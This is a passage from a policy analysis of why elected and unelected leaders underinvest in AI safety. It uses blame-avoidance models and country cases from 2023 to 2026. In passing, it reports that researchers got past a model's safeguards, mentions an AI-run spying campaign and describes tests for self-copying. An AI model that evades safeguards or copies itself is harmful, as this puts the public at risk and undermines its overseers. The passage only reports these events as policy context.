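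Interest faded faster in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The later question allowed one answer instead of two, which exaggerates the fall but could not explain most of it.

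Heerma van Voss, a researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, finds that government investment in prevention tends to follow a "boom-and-bust" pattern, surging after each major crisis. Public support for prevention may not fall as far as spending does. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, after most people had stopped thinking about COVID-19, support for more prevention spending had dropped by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but people still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

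If AI follows the same pattern, governments would pass most safety measures in the months after a scare. Measures that need new money every year, such as a government laboratory for testing models, would later be the easiest to let lapse.

### Three models of why leaders neglect prevention

Political scientists have also used formal models, which describe mathematically how people with given aims and information would behave. These models help explain why sensible voters and capable leaders could still end up with too little prevention.

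*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) describes a public that cannot see how able a policymaker is or what precautions the policymaker has taken. People see only the results, and use them to decide whether to keep the policymaker in office. In this situation, a policymaker who wants to stay will neglect a crisis that is rare enough, even if it could be catastrophic, and work on making normal times go well.

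In an invented example, a leader has time for only one of two projects. An economic project would raise the chance of re-election from 50% to 60% if there is no crisis. A safety project would prevent a crisis that has a 1% chance of happening and that would certainly lose the leader the election. The chance of re-election is 59.4% with the economic project and 50% with the safety project. The leader would choose safety only if the chance of a crisis were above about 17%. This threshold is the same whether the crisis would kill a hundred people or a million, because the leader would lose the election either way.

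Voters' distrust of politicians could have a similar effect. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who do not know politicians' true motives. In the model, fully rational voters are certain that leaders spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. Gilens and colleagues connect this to voters' fear that politicians will misuse the money.

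That fear could lead to too little spending. Suppose that 80 of every 100 politicians are honest. An honest one proposes a large prevention programme 10% of the time. A dishonest one does so 60% of the time, to steer contracts to friends. Then 8 honest and 12 dishonest politicians propose one, so a leader who does has only a 40% chance of being honest. A newcomer has an 80% chance, so voters are right to prefer the newcomer. Honest leaders who understand this will avoid proposing such programmes.

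Voters might suspect that a strict AI safety rule is really a favour to large companies, which can afford to comply when small rivals cannot. Verasight's survey found that many Americans thought rules written by the industry would mainly benefit companies. But Gilens and colleagues found that people did not think the risk of misspent money was a very good reason to prioritise relief over prevention. Distrust may matter more when voters have a particular politician in mind.

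The third model is about terrorism. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) distinguishes protection that voters can see and that works against one method of attack, such as airport screening, from general protection that they can't see, such as infiltrating a terrorist group. The distinction matters because terrorists can switch to a method that the visible protection doesn't cover.

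Suppose attackers succeed half the time, whether they target planes or trains. Screening air passengers would cut their success rate against planes to 10%, while infiltrating their group would cut it to 30% against both targets. If the government chooses screening, the attackers move to trains and still succeed half the time, so infiltration would save more lives. But passengers see the screening whenever they fly, so a leader who wants credit has a reason to prefer it. Healy and Malhotra similarly suggest that the United States may have focused too much on airline security after September 2001 and neglected flood defences.

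If a rule stopped one company's chatbot from answering questions about pathogens, a journalist could check that it worked, but an attacker could switch to another company's model. A better system for detecting new diseases would help no matter which model the attacker had used, but few voters would know it existed.

### When prevention is worth it to the leader

The formula in the first section treated the political cost of a safety rule as a single number. It is more useful to separate the votes a measure costs from the credit it earns. A leader who cares only about votes will then act when

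(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *a* × *L* > *c* − *r*,

where *a* and *L* are still the chance of blame and the share of the vote it would cost, and

- *p*₀ is the chance of a disaster during the term without the measure
- *p*₁ is the chance with it
- *c* is the share of the vote the measure costs
- *r* is the share of the vote it earns in credit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that if a disaster happens, there is a 50% chance that voters blame the leader, who would then lose 6 points. A preventive measure earns no credit and loses the leader 0.3 points, because it annoys companies and donors who would otherwise help the campaign. If the measure lowers the risk of a disaster from 5% to 2%, it prevents an average loss of 0.03 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.09 points. That is less than 0.3, so the leader does nothing. If a more dangerous model raises the risk to 20% and the measure would lower it to 5%, the measure prevents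 an average loss of 0.15 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.45 points, and the leader acts.

With these numbers, the leader will adopt the measure only if it lowers the risk by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows how other changes affect the decision.

| Situation | Average saving (points) | Cost minus credit (points) | Does the leader act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls from 5% to 2% | 0.09 | 0.30 | No |
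| Risk falls from 20% to 5% | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Risk falls from 5% to 2%, and the measure earns 0.25 points of credit | 0.09 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Risk falls from 20% to 5%, but blame would cost only 2 points | 0.15 | 0.30 | No |
| Risk falls from 20% to 5%, but only half the term is left | 0.24 | 0.30 | No |

A small amount of credit can therefore change a leader's decision as much as a large rise in risk. This is why the dispute between Healy and Malhotra, on one side, and Gilens and colleagues, on the other, matters for AI. Leaders will wait until the danger is severe if voters never notice prevention, but they might act much earlier if publicity can win them even a quarter of a point.

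A loss of 6 points is also a high estimate compared with the research on storms, where presidents lost less than one point in a county even when they refused it aid. Leaders can sometimes reduce the loss further by spending taxpayers' money on relief afterwards. But the federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast after Katrina, and Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

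The formula also keeps *a* fixed, although adopting a visible measure may lower it.

### How much time the leader has left

The last row of the table assumes the risk is spread evenly over the term. A 20% risk over a full term is about 10.6% over half of one, and a 5% risk is about 2.5%. With half the term left, the measure lowers the risk before the election by 8 percentage points instead of 15. Companies and donors still object just as strongly, so a measure that was worth adopting at the start of the term no longer is.

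Delays make the saving even smaller. If the leader has two years left and the government needs one of them to hire staff and write standards, voters get only one year of protection before the election, and the average falls to about 0.12 points.

Leaders should therefore be most willing to adopt costly safety measures soon after an election, unless the danger suddenly grows. A party that expects to stay in power for several terms has more reason to act than a leader who is about to retire. Longer terms might not bring leaders more credit, though, since Healy and Malhotra found no reward even for projects the government finished within one term. The extra years would mainly expose leaders to blame.

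### What would be best for the country

Suppose a disaster would do $200 billion of harm, counting deaths as well as damage, and the measure would cost the economy $2 billion. Lowering the risk from 5% to 2% would prevent an average of $6 billion of harm, three times the measure's cost. The country should adopt the measure, but the leader in the example above would not.

The gap grows with the size of the disaster. If the harm were $2 trillion, the measure would be worth 30 times its cost to the country. The leader might still lose only 6 points, because voters can do little more to punish a leader than vote for someone else. A leader who thinks only about votes will also ignore harm to people in other countries and harm that happens after the next election. AI could cause a lot of both kinds of harm, since people around the world use the same models and a company may take years to discover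 what a model can do.

Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a measure would lower the risk of the $200 billion disaster from 20% to 5%, but would cost the economy $50 billion by keeping useful AI out of hospitals and businesses. It would prevent an average of $30 billion of harm, so the country would be better off without it. But if the cost were spread so thinly that the leader lost only 0.3 points, the leader would adopt it. Leaders are most likely to make this mistake just after a disaster.

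### Duty, belief and reputation

Leaders also act from duty, and preparedness spending is some evidence of this. Presidential administrations kept it up for 20 years although it won them no votes. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election, but supportive counties received no more preparedness money than others. Politicians seem to have used relief to help their supporters and left preparedness largely to officials' judgement of need. That also helps explain why there was so little preparedness money.

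In November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. He might have acted out of duty, since he could not run again and no pandemic had begun, but fear of blame alone could also explain the request. Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed his administration over its lack of preparation two months earlier, and a deadly strain of bird flu was spreading in Asia.

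Healy and Malhotra answer the objection with Mayhew's argument that politicians with higher aims still have to win re-election first. That doesn't apply to a president in a second term, and even leaders who face re-election can lose a few votes and still win. In the example, a leader willing to give up a quarter of a point to protect the country would adopt the measure that lowers the risk from 5% to 2%. A sense of duty can therefore be enough when the electoral loss is small. It is less likely to be enough when a measure would lose the leader several points or the support of the party's largest donors.

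A leader's beliefs affect the decision through *p*₀ and *p*₁. Two leaders with the same incentives will act differently if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster the way engineers measure the chance of a flood, so a leader can usually find a respectable expert who thinks the risk is low. A leader can therefore easily believe whatever is politically convenient, and other people can't easily tell that this is why the leader believes it.

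Concern for reputation may not help either. In Fox and Van Weelden's model, it causes the neglect, because the public judges the policymaker by results alone. Leaders who care more about how historians will see them have better-informed judges, since historians can learn from the archives what the government did. But historians also need some way to tell what would have happened otherwise. Frances Kelsey became famous for keeping thalidomide off the American market because Americans could see how many children the drug had harmed abroad. A leader who prevented an AI disaster might get similar recognition only if a similar disaster happened in another country that had not taken the same precautions.

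## How leaders guard against blame while still promoting AI

Governments outside the United States have mostly guarded against blame for AI in ways that put little burden on the industry. They have renamed institutions, signed joint declarations and relied on tests that companies can refuse. The European Union (EU) and China also have binding rules, but the EU has postponed some of them, and China's mainly cover the content that AI systems produce.

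### Three ways to avoid blame

The political scientist Christopher Hood divides blame avoidance into three strategies, which Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, define roughly as follows:

- **Presentational strategies** change how people see a problem, through spin, excuses or justifications. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suited a government that was promoting AI, because it suggested that the danger came from criminals and hostile states more than from the technology.
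- **Agency strategies** change who is formally responsible, for example by delegating. In November 2026 nine governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration with AI companies. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes the statement that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. If responsibility belongs to everyone, voters may find it harder to blame one leader.
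- **Policy strategies** change the policy itself, so that officials have fewer decisions to defend or critics have less to attack. In 2026 the EU banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, and postponed rules that would have cost many businesses money. Hardly anyone objects to the ban.

A leader can change how they present a disaster after it happens, but delegation and policy changes deflect blame only if they are already in place. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) make a similar distinction between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. Leaders who fear an AI disaster therefore have a reason to act beforehand, even if their only aim is to shift blame to someone else.

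Hood and his co-authors studied how officials behaved during two failures of British school exams. In Scotland in 2000, 16,748 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, exam boards had moved grade boundaries too far, and 1,945 candidates later received better overall grades. The researchers expected officials to deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and finally admit the problem and accept responsibility. Officials followed this pattern only loosely, and ministers took two to three weeks to reach the final stage.

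The researchers also estimated how each response affected blame in the next day's newspapers. The results cast doubt on how well presentational strategies work and on whether delegating to a separate agency protects a minister. England's education secretary resigned a month after the chair of the exam regulator had left. Two exam failures are weak evidence about an AI disaster, but they suggest that leaders could overestimate how much a new name or an independent body protects them.

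### How a cheap measure can replace a useful one

The formula in the previous section kept *a*, the chance that voters blame the leader, the same whatever the leader did. If a measure can change both the risk and the chance of blame, the leader will adopt it when

(*p*₀ × *a*₀ − *p*₁ × *a*₁) × *L* > *c* − *r*,

where *a*₀ is the chance of blame without the measure and *a*₁ is the chance with it.

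In the earlier example, a safety rule lowered the risk of a disaster from 20% to 5%. The chance of blame was 50%, and the leader would lose 6 points if blamed and 0.3 points for adopting the rule. Suppose the leader could also sign a declaration without losing any points, and that it leaves the risk at 20% but lowers the chance of blame to 30%.

| Choice | Average saving (points) | Cost minus credit (points) | Net gain (points) |
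|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule only | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Declaration only | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Safety rule after signing the declaration | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

Without the declaration, the leader would have adopted the safety rule. After signing the declaration, the leader has less blame to fear and no longer gains enough from the rule to adopt it. The country therefore faces a 20% risk instead of 5%.

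This happens only if the declaration impresses voters. If it lowered the chance of blame only to 45%, instead of 30%, the safety rule would still save the leader about 0.4 points, and the leader would adopt the rule as well.

### Britain

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, China, the EU and the United States were among more than 25 signatories to the summit's declaration on cooperation. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* calls his regulatory approach non-binding, though his government said it might consider binding measures in some circumstances. Sunak could therefore claim credit for leading the world on AI safety without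 placing binding requirements on companies.

Labour took office in July 2024 with plans for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but its first legislative programme contained no AI bill. By January 2025 Keir Starmer's government was presenting AI mainly as a source of growth. In February it refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. It said the statement did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*.

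The institute changed its name soon after the summit. It also announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the change as part of a wider shift due in large part to the new Trump administration, which associated "AI safety" with left-wing social policy. Britain may have wanted both to reassure the industry and to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

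The government's plans for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026 again left out an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). The plans did include a bill that would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Starmer, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In October, Narayan called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The government announced plans to change the law and create a new system for responding to AI incidents. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules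 should go and which risks they should cover.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Labour-chaired Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps, including no legal right to examine a model before release, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so it depends on companies' cooperation. The committee argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. If ministers accepted this, they could present a safety rule as part of their growth policy and lose less support over it.

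In early December Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and contrasted the AI Security Institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to foreign models it needs to protect itself.

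This is a serious argument, because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models and could decide that Britain isn't worth the trouble. It also has a political advantage. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. If the talks fail, Burnham can share the blame with other governments. He has kept the option of acting before they finish. But if a disaster happened first, his opponents could point out that his government had ruled out compulsory testing a day after the head of MI6 publicly called for independent checks.

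### France

President Emmanuel Macron's government has changed its position on AI rules more than once. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company that had raised €105 million in June 2023. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, previously Macron's digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

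The Paris summit of February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. France called it the AI Action Summit, and Macron used it to announce private investment. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed in Seoul the year before to define risk thresholds for AI in Paris. Instead, the summit ended in a 799-word statement, which Olson thought would do almost nothing for safety (*Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*).

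By 2026 Macron was talking about danger again. At the G7 summit in June, he urged wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI. On 9 November he brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in person and by video, and warned of "real risks to our collective security". The meeting produced the Paris Call, whose company signatories promised to disclose their models' known risks and install ways to shut models down, including during training. The signatories also planned systems for sharing alerts about serious incidents.

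Early reports differed on who had signed the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies the next day, while the Dutch government listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration contained no shared risk limits, 21 months after the summit that was supposed to set them.

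Three weeks later, Macron returned to promoting AI. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a "historic" public-private initiative for European AI research. On the same day, Macron's office published a second "Paris call", this one for European technological leadership and competitiveness. Macron cannot run for re-election in 2027, so he may have made these announcements more for his legacy and French influence than for votes.

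### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. In 2026 the EU postponed these rules by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The main group will now apply from December 2027.

The amendment that postponed these duties also banned nudification apps, and the ban extends to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It took effect in December 2026. The harm is easy to understand, and few respectable companies lose money from the ban. British ministers have also been drawn to similar measures. In the October speech, Narayan mentioned a British ban on making such images before turning to the dangers of advanced models.

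The ban should help people these apps would otherwise have harmed, so it is not purely symbolic. But it could make the EU look strict on AI while other people wait longer for protection. The postponed duties would have covered systems like the one Dutch officials used to select childcare claims for investigation.

The EU did not postpone its rules for the most advanced models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with these binding rules, and developers that do not follow the code must show compliance in another way. The code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

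These rules are evidence against the prediction that, until a disaster seems close, leaders adopt only protections that require little sacrifice. The EU may have adopted them partly because few European countries have a leading AI company to lose. France, which does have one, resisted the rules. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, is also not directly elected, so it may be less sensitive to short-term political pressure.

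### India

Narendra Modi's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 provides good evidence that leaders claim credit, but little that they guard against blame. Its name continued the move away from the word "Safety" in the name of Sunak's summit. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) reports that Macron praised the digital systems that serve India's 1.4 billion people. He described a Mumbai street vendor who couldn't open a bank account ten years earlier and can now accept instant payments. This was a foreign president praising India for something its voters could see, though digital payments do not depend on advanced AI.

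Leaders of developing countries may worry more about missing out on AI than about an AI disaster. Organisers of the United Nations' first global meeting on AI governance, in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first.

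Indians also showed the weakest support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey. India did not sign the Paris Call, although Modi had co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit with Macron. If Modi expects little blame for an AI disaster, he has little reason to spend effort avoiding it.

### China

China is the hardest case for an argument based on elections because its leaders do not face competitive ones. They can still have similar incentives to promote AI and fear a disaster, for three reasons.

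The Chinese Communist Party justifies its rule partly on the grounds that it makes the country richer and stronger. A successful AI industry supports that claim, and a disaster caused by Chinese AI would weaken it.

**Social stability.** People who cannot vote a government out can still protest. In November 2022, protests against COVID-19 restrictions spread to many Chinese cities, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. The economic cost of the restrictions and the spread of the virus also contributed to the decision.

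**Officials' accountability.** Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion. Growth in their area can help their careers, but under the "one-vote veto" system a serious failure on safety or public order can cancel out good results in other work. Weaver found a similar negativity bias in voters. In 2003 the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts over the cover-up of the SARS outbreak, and in 2020 the party replaced its leaders in Hubei province and in Wuhan, the provincial capital, after the first COVID-19 outbreak.

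China's top leader stayed in power after both outbreaks. Agency strategies may therefore work better in China than in a democracy, because the leadership can choose which officials to punish and censor anyone who blames someone higher up. But officials who fear punishment have a reason to hide bad news, so the head of a Chinese laboratory or a city official who learned that a model was dangerous might delay reporting it.

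China's emergency planning treats AI as a possible cause of national disaster. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Guidelines issued in September 2025 sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover what companies should do to prepare for, monitor, respond to and recover from incidents.

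But the guidelines are not binding, and neither is the government's AI safety framework, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Seventeen companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

The strictest Chinese rules cover public chatbots and similar services. Since August 2023, providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Their models must also uphold "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues, who want China to require tests for catastrophic risks, conclude that its current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

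China imposed binding rules on AI within nine months of ChatGPT's launch, without waiting for a disaster. The rules targeted a danger the Communist Party had long feared, the spread of unapproved political ideas. For engineered pathogens and loss of control over AI, China has relied mostly on plans, guidance and promises, as Britain and France have.

### Telling real protection from display

Four questions help to show whether a measure is likely to reduce the risk of a disaster or only the blame for one:

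1. **Does it bind?** A company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient.
2. **Who checks?** Narayan's speech recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.
3. **What happens on a breach?** A fine or a blocked release gives companies a reason to comply.
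4. **Does it cost the industry anything?** If companies do not have to spend money, wait or give anything up, they are probably doing what they would have done anyway.

The table applies these questions to the Paris Call and to China's security assessment for public AI services.

| Question | Paris Call | China's security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | No | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion |
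| Who checks? | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Government regulators |
| What happens on a breach? | No penalty | A provider that does not pass may not launch |
| Does it cost the industry anything? | Little | Testing, registration and possible delay |

By this test, the Paris Call is mostly symbolic. Britain signed it in November, endorsing its commitment to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Less than a month later, Reynolds rejected a law that would have made independent testing compulsory. Britain could do both because the declaration doesn't require such a law.

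The Chinese assessment does well on all four questions but may still protect poorly against a pathogen or an AI agent that escapes. A model could pass because it avoids forbidden political topics, yet give dangerous help with biology. A company could also use a powerful model internally without offering it to the public. The questions are therefore useful only when asked about a particular danger, because a strict rule against one kind of harm is little evidence that a government protects against another.

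The question about cost can also mislead. Sharing an early warning about a cyberattack costs a company little and could prevent a lot of damage, while an expensive reporting rule might produce documents that nobody reads. Cost is best used as a clue to whether companies have changed their behaviour.

### When the threat has really changed

Governments may have replaced "safety" with "security" because the threat changed. The director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has said that malicious groups are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. A government that takes this seriously has good reason to put security experts in charge. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues that preparing for AI-enabled attacks and learning what models can do serve both safety and national security. Politicians uninterested in AI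 safety could still support such work for honest reasons.

The timing of the British change makes a purely technical explanation less convincing. The change came in the same month as the Paris summit, where American Vice President JD Vance attacked "hand-wringing about safety", and seven months before Anthropic detected the AI-run spying campaign. Dropping research on bias also had little to do with new danger from hackers. But models' hacking skills were already improving by then, and political and technical motives could both have led to the decision. The Paris Call uses both "safety" and "security" and covers loss of control, so the broader concern has returned to at least some official language.

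Measures that leaders adopt for show can still reduce risk. The AI Security Institute may have helped successive governments look responsible, but it also employs more than a hundred technical experts who study how advanced models behave. If Parliament later requires testing, Britain will already have people who know how to do it. The alert systems in the Paris Call could also help governments respond faster if the signatories build them. Critics can also judge a government against its public promises.

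These benefits have to outweigh the risk that a cheap measure makes a leader less interested in a useful one. They are more likely to do so when a measure funds staff, equipment or regular testing, because those remain useful after public attention fades. The Manchester Compact will be easier to judge in 2027 if the published agreement specifies risk limits, who will check them and what happens to a company that exceeds them.

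## The United States in 2025 and 2026

The actions of Donald Trump's administration broadly fit the argument. It promoted AI loudly, became stricter when a new model seemed able to help hackers cripple important computer systems, and produced a voluntary safety agreement five weeks before the midterms. But its strictest measure followed a private security warning almost five months before the election, so fear of angry voters explains only part of what it did, and lobbying by technology executives explains much of the rest.

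### Deregulation before Mythos

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The order had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on any with possible military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building". In December, Trump issued the order against state AI rules.

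Fear of blame probably had little to do with these decisions, since AI had not yet caused a disaster that would make voters regret the loss of Biden's order. Sincere belief in deregulation, the wish to please technology companies and the wish to undo Biden's work were all reasons to make the same decisions, so it is impossible to tell from the decisions alone which mattered most.

By March 2026 the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", the first time this had happened to an American company, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses of its models. Anthropic sued and accused the government of illegal retaliation,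 the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The dispute makes it harder to tell why officials later restricted Anthropic's models.

### Mythos and the talk of vetting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos. Because of the model's hacking abilities, the company shared it only with selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount that some of the large companies that tried it warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure.

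The White House soon sought to work with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported talks about using Mythos inside the government. The next day an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, planned to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the end of the month officials were drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

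The threat itself explains this change better than hostility to Anthropic, which cannot explain why officials were moving closer to a company that some of them disliked. Even David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March and dismissed most warnings about AI, said the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side". He had no obvious reason to say this unless he believed it.

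The most direct evidence that officials also feared blame is a New York Times report of 4 May, which Citizen Digital relayed. The Times described officials' wish to avoid political fallout from a cyberattack, growing public anxiety about jobs, energy costs, education and mental health, and concern in both parties in Congress. These pressures seem to have made the White House more willing to vet models before release.

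The Axios report doesn't show how much the fear of fallout mattered. Its account of officials' motives did not come from Trump, and an official who feared only the attack itself would have proposed the same tests. At least one plan may also have been older than the panic. One of Axios' sources said that before Mythos appeared, officials had already been working on a plan to make the Pentagon test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them.

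### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The president's advisers disagreed in public. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said on 6 May that companies should release risky new models only once the models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Wiles replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Meanwhile, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

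The draft order was much milder than Hassett's idea. Companies could choose to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, and some were already travelling to Washington when he called off the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had phoned Trump to object. Sacks reportedly feared that the tests would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could make them compulsory.

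Lobbying is the best explanation for the cancellation, because the threat from Mythos had not changed overnight. Many of Trump's own supporters favored testing. More than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters published the next day by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% wanted the government to test models before release. If few of these people would change their vote over AI, as the polls on salience suggest, Trump could disappoint them with little political risk.

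The industry was divided, however. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg ran companies that competed with them. The callers may also have persuaded Trump on the merits. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that". Someone who believed this would have cancelled the order even if the callers had not been donors. No public evidence shows whether Trump cancelled it for this reason or because of the callers' donations.

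On 2 June, twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main difference, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), is that the government's early access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days and that the new text gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

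Judging by the two texts, the executives' lobbying left the testing system in place but cut the potential delay for participating companies to a third of what it had been.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models were powerful enough to be covered, using secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The same part of the order ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing.

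Other parts told agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a clearing house for finding and repairing software flaws. Few voters would notice these measures, so they are some evidence that officials wanted to prevent an attack and not only to look prepared for one.

### The restrictions of June

Ten days later, the government used a different law to do something close to what the order had ruled out. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Trump agreed that this was a risk. Just after 5 p.m. that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without government approval.

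Fortune (2026) reported that the rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and that the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), export-control law had never before been applied to people who merely used a model.

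OpenAI came under pressure too. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this should not "become the long-term default". That same day the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew its directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Officials also lifted the restrictions on OpenAI.

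This was the administration's strictest action on AI, and there are at least four explanations for it.

The evidence is strongest for **a security warning**, since Trump's officials acted on the same day that Jassy called. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry that someone connected to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the problem with Fable 5 was relatively simple and that other available models could do the same things. If so, officials misjudged the danger, but they could still have been sincerely alarmed.

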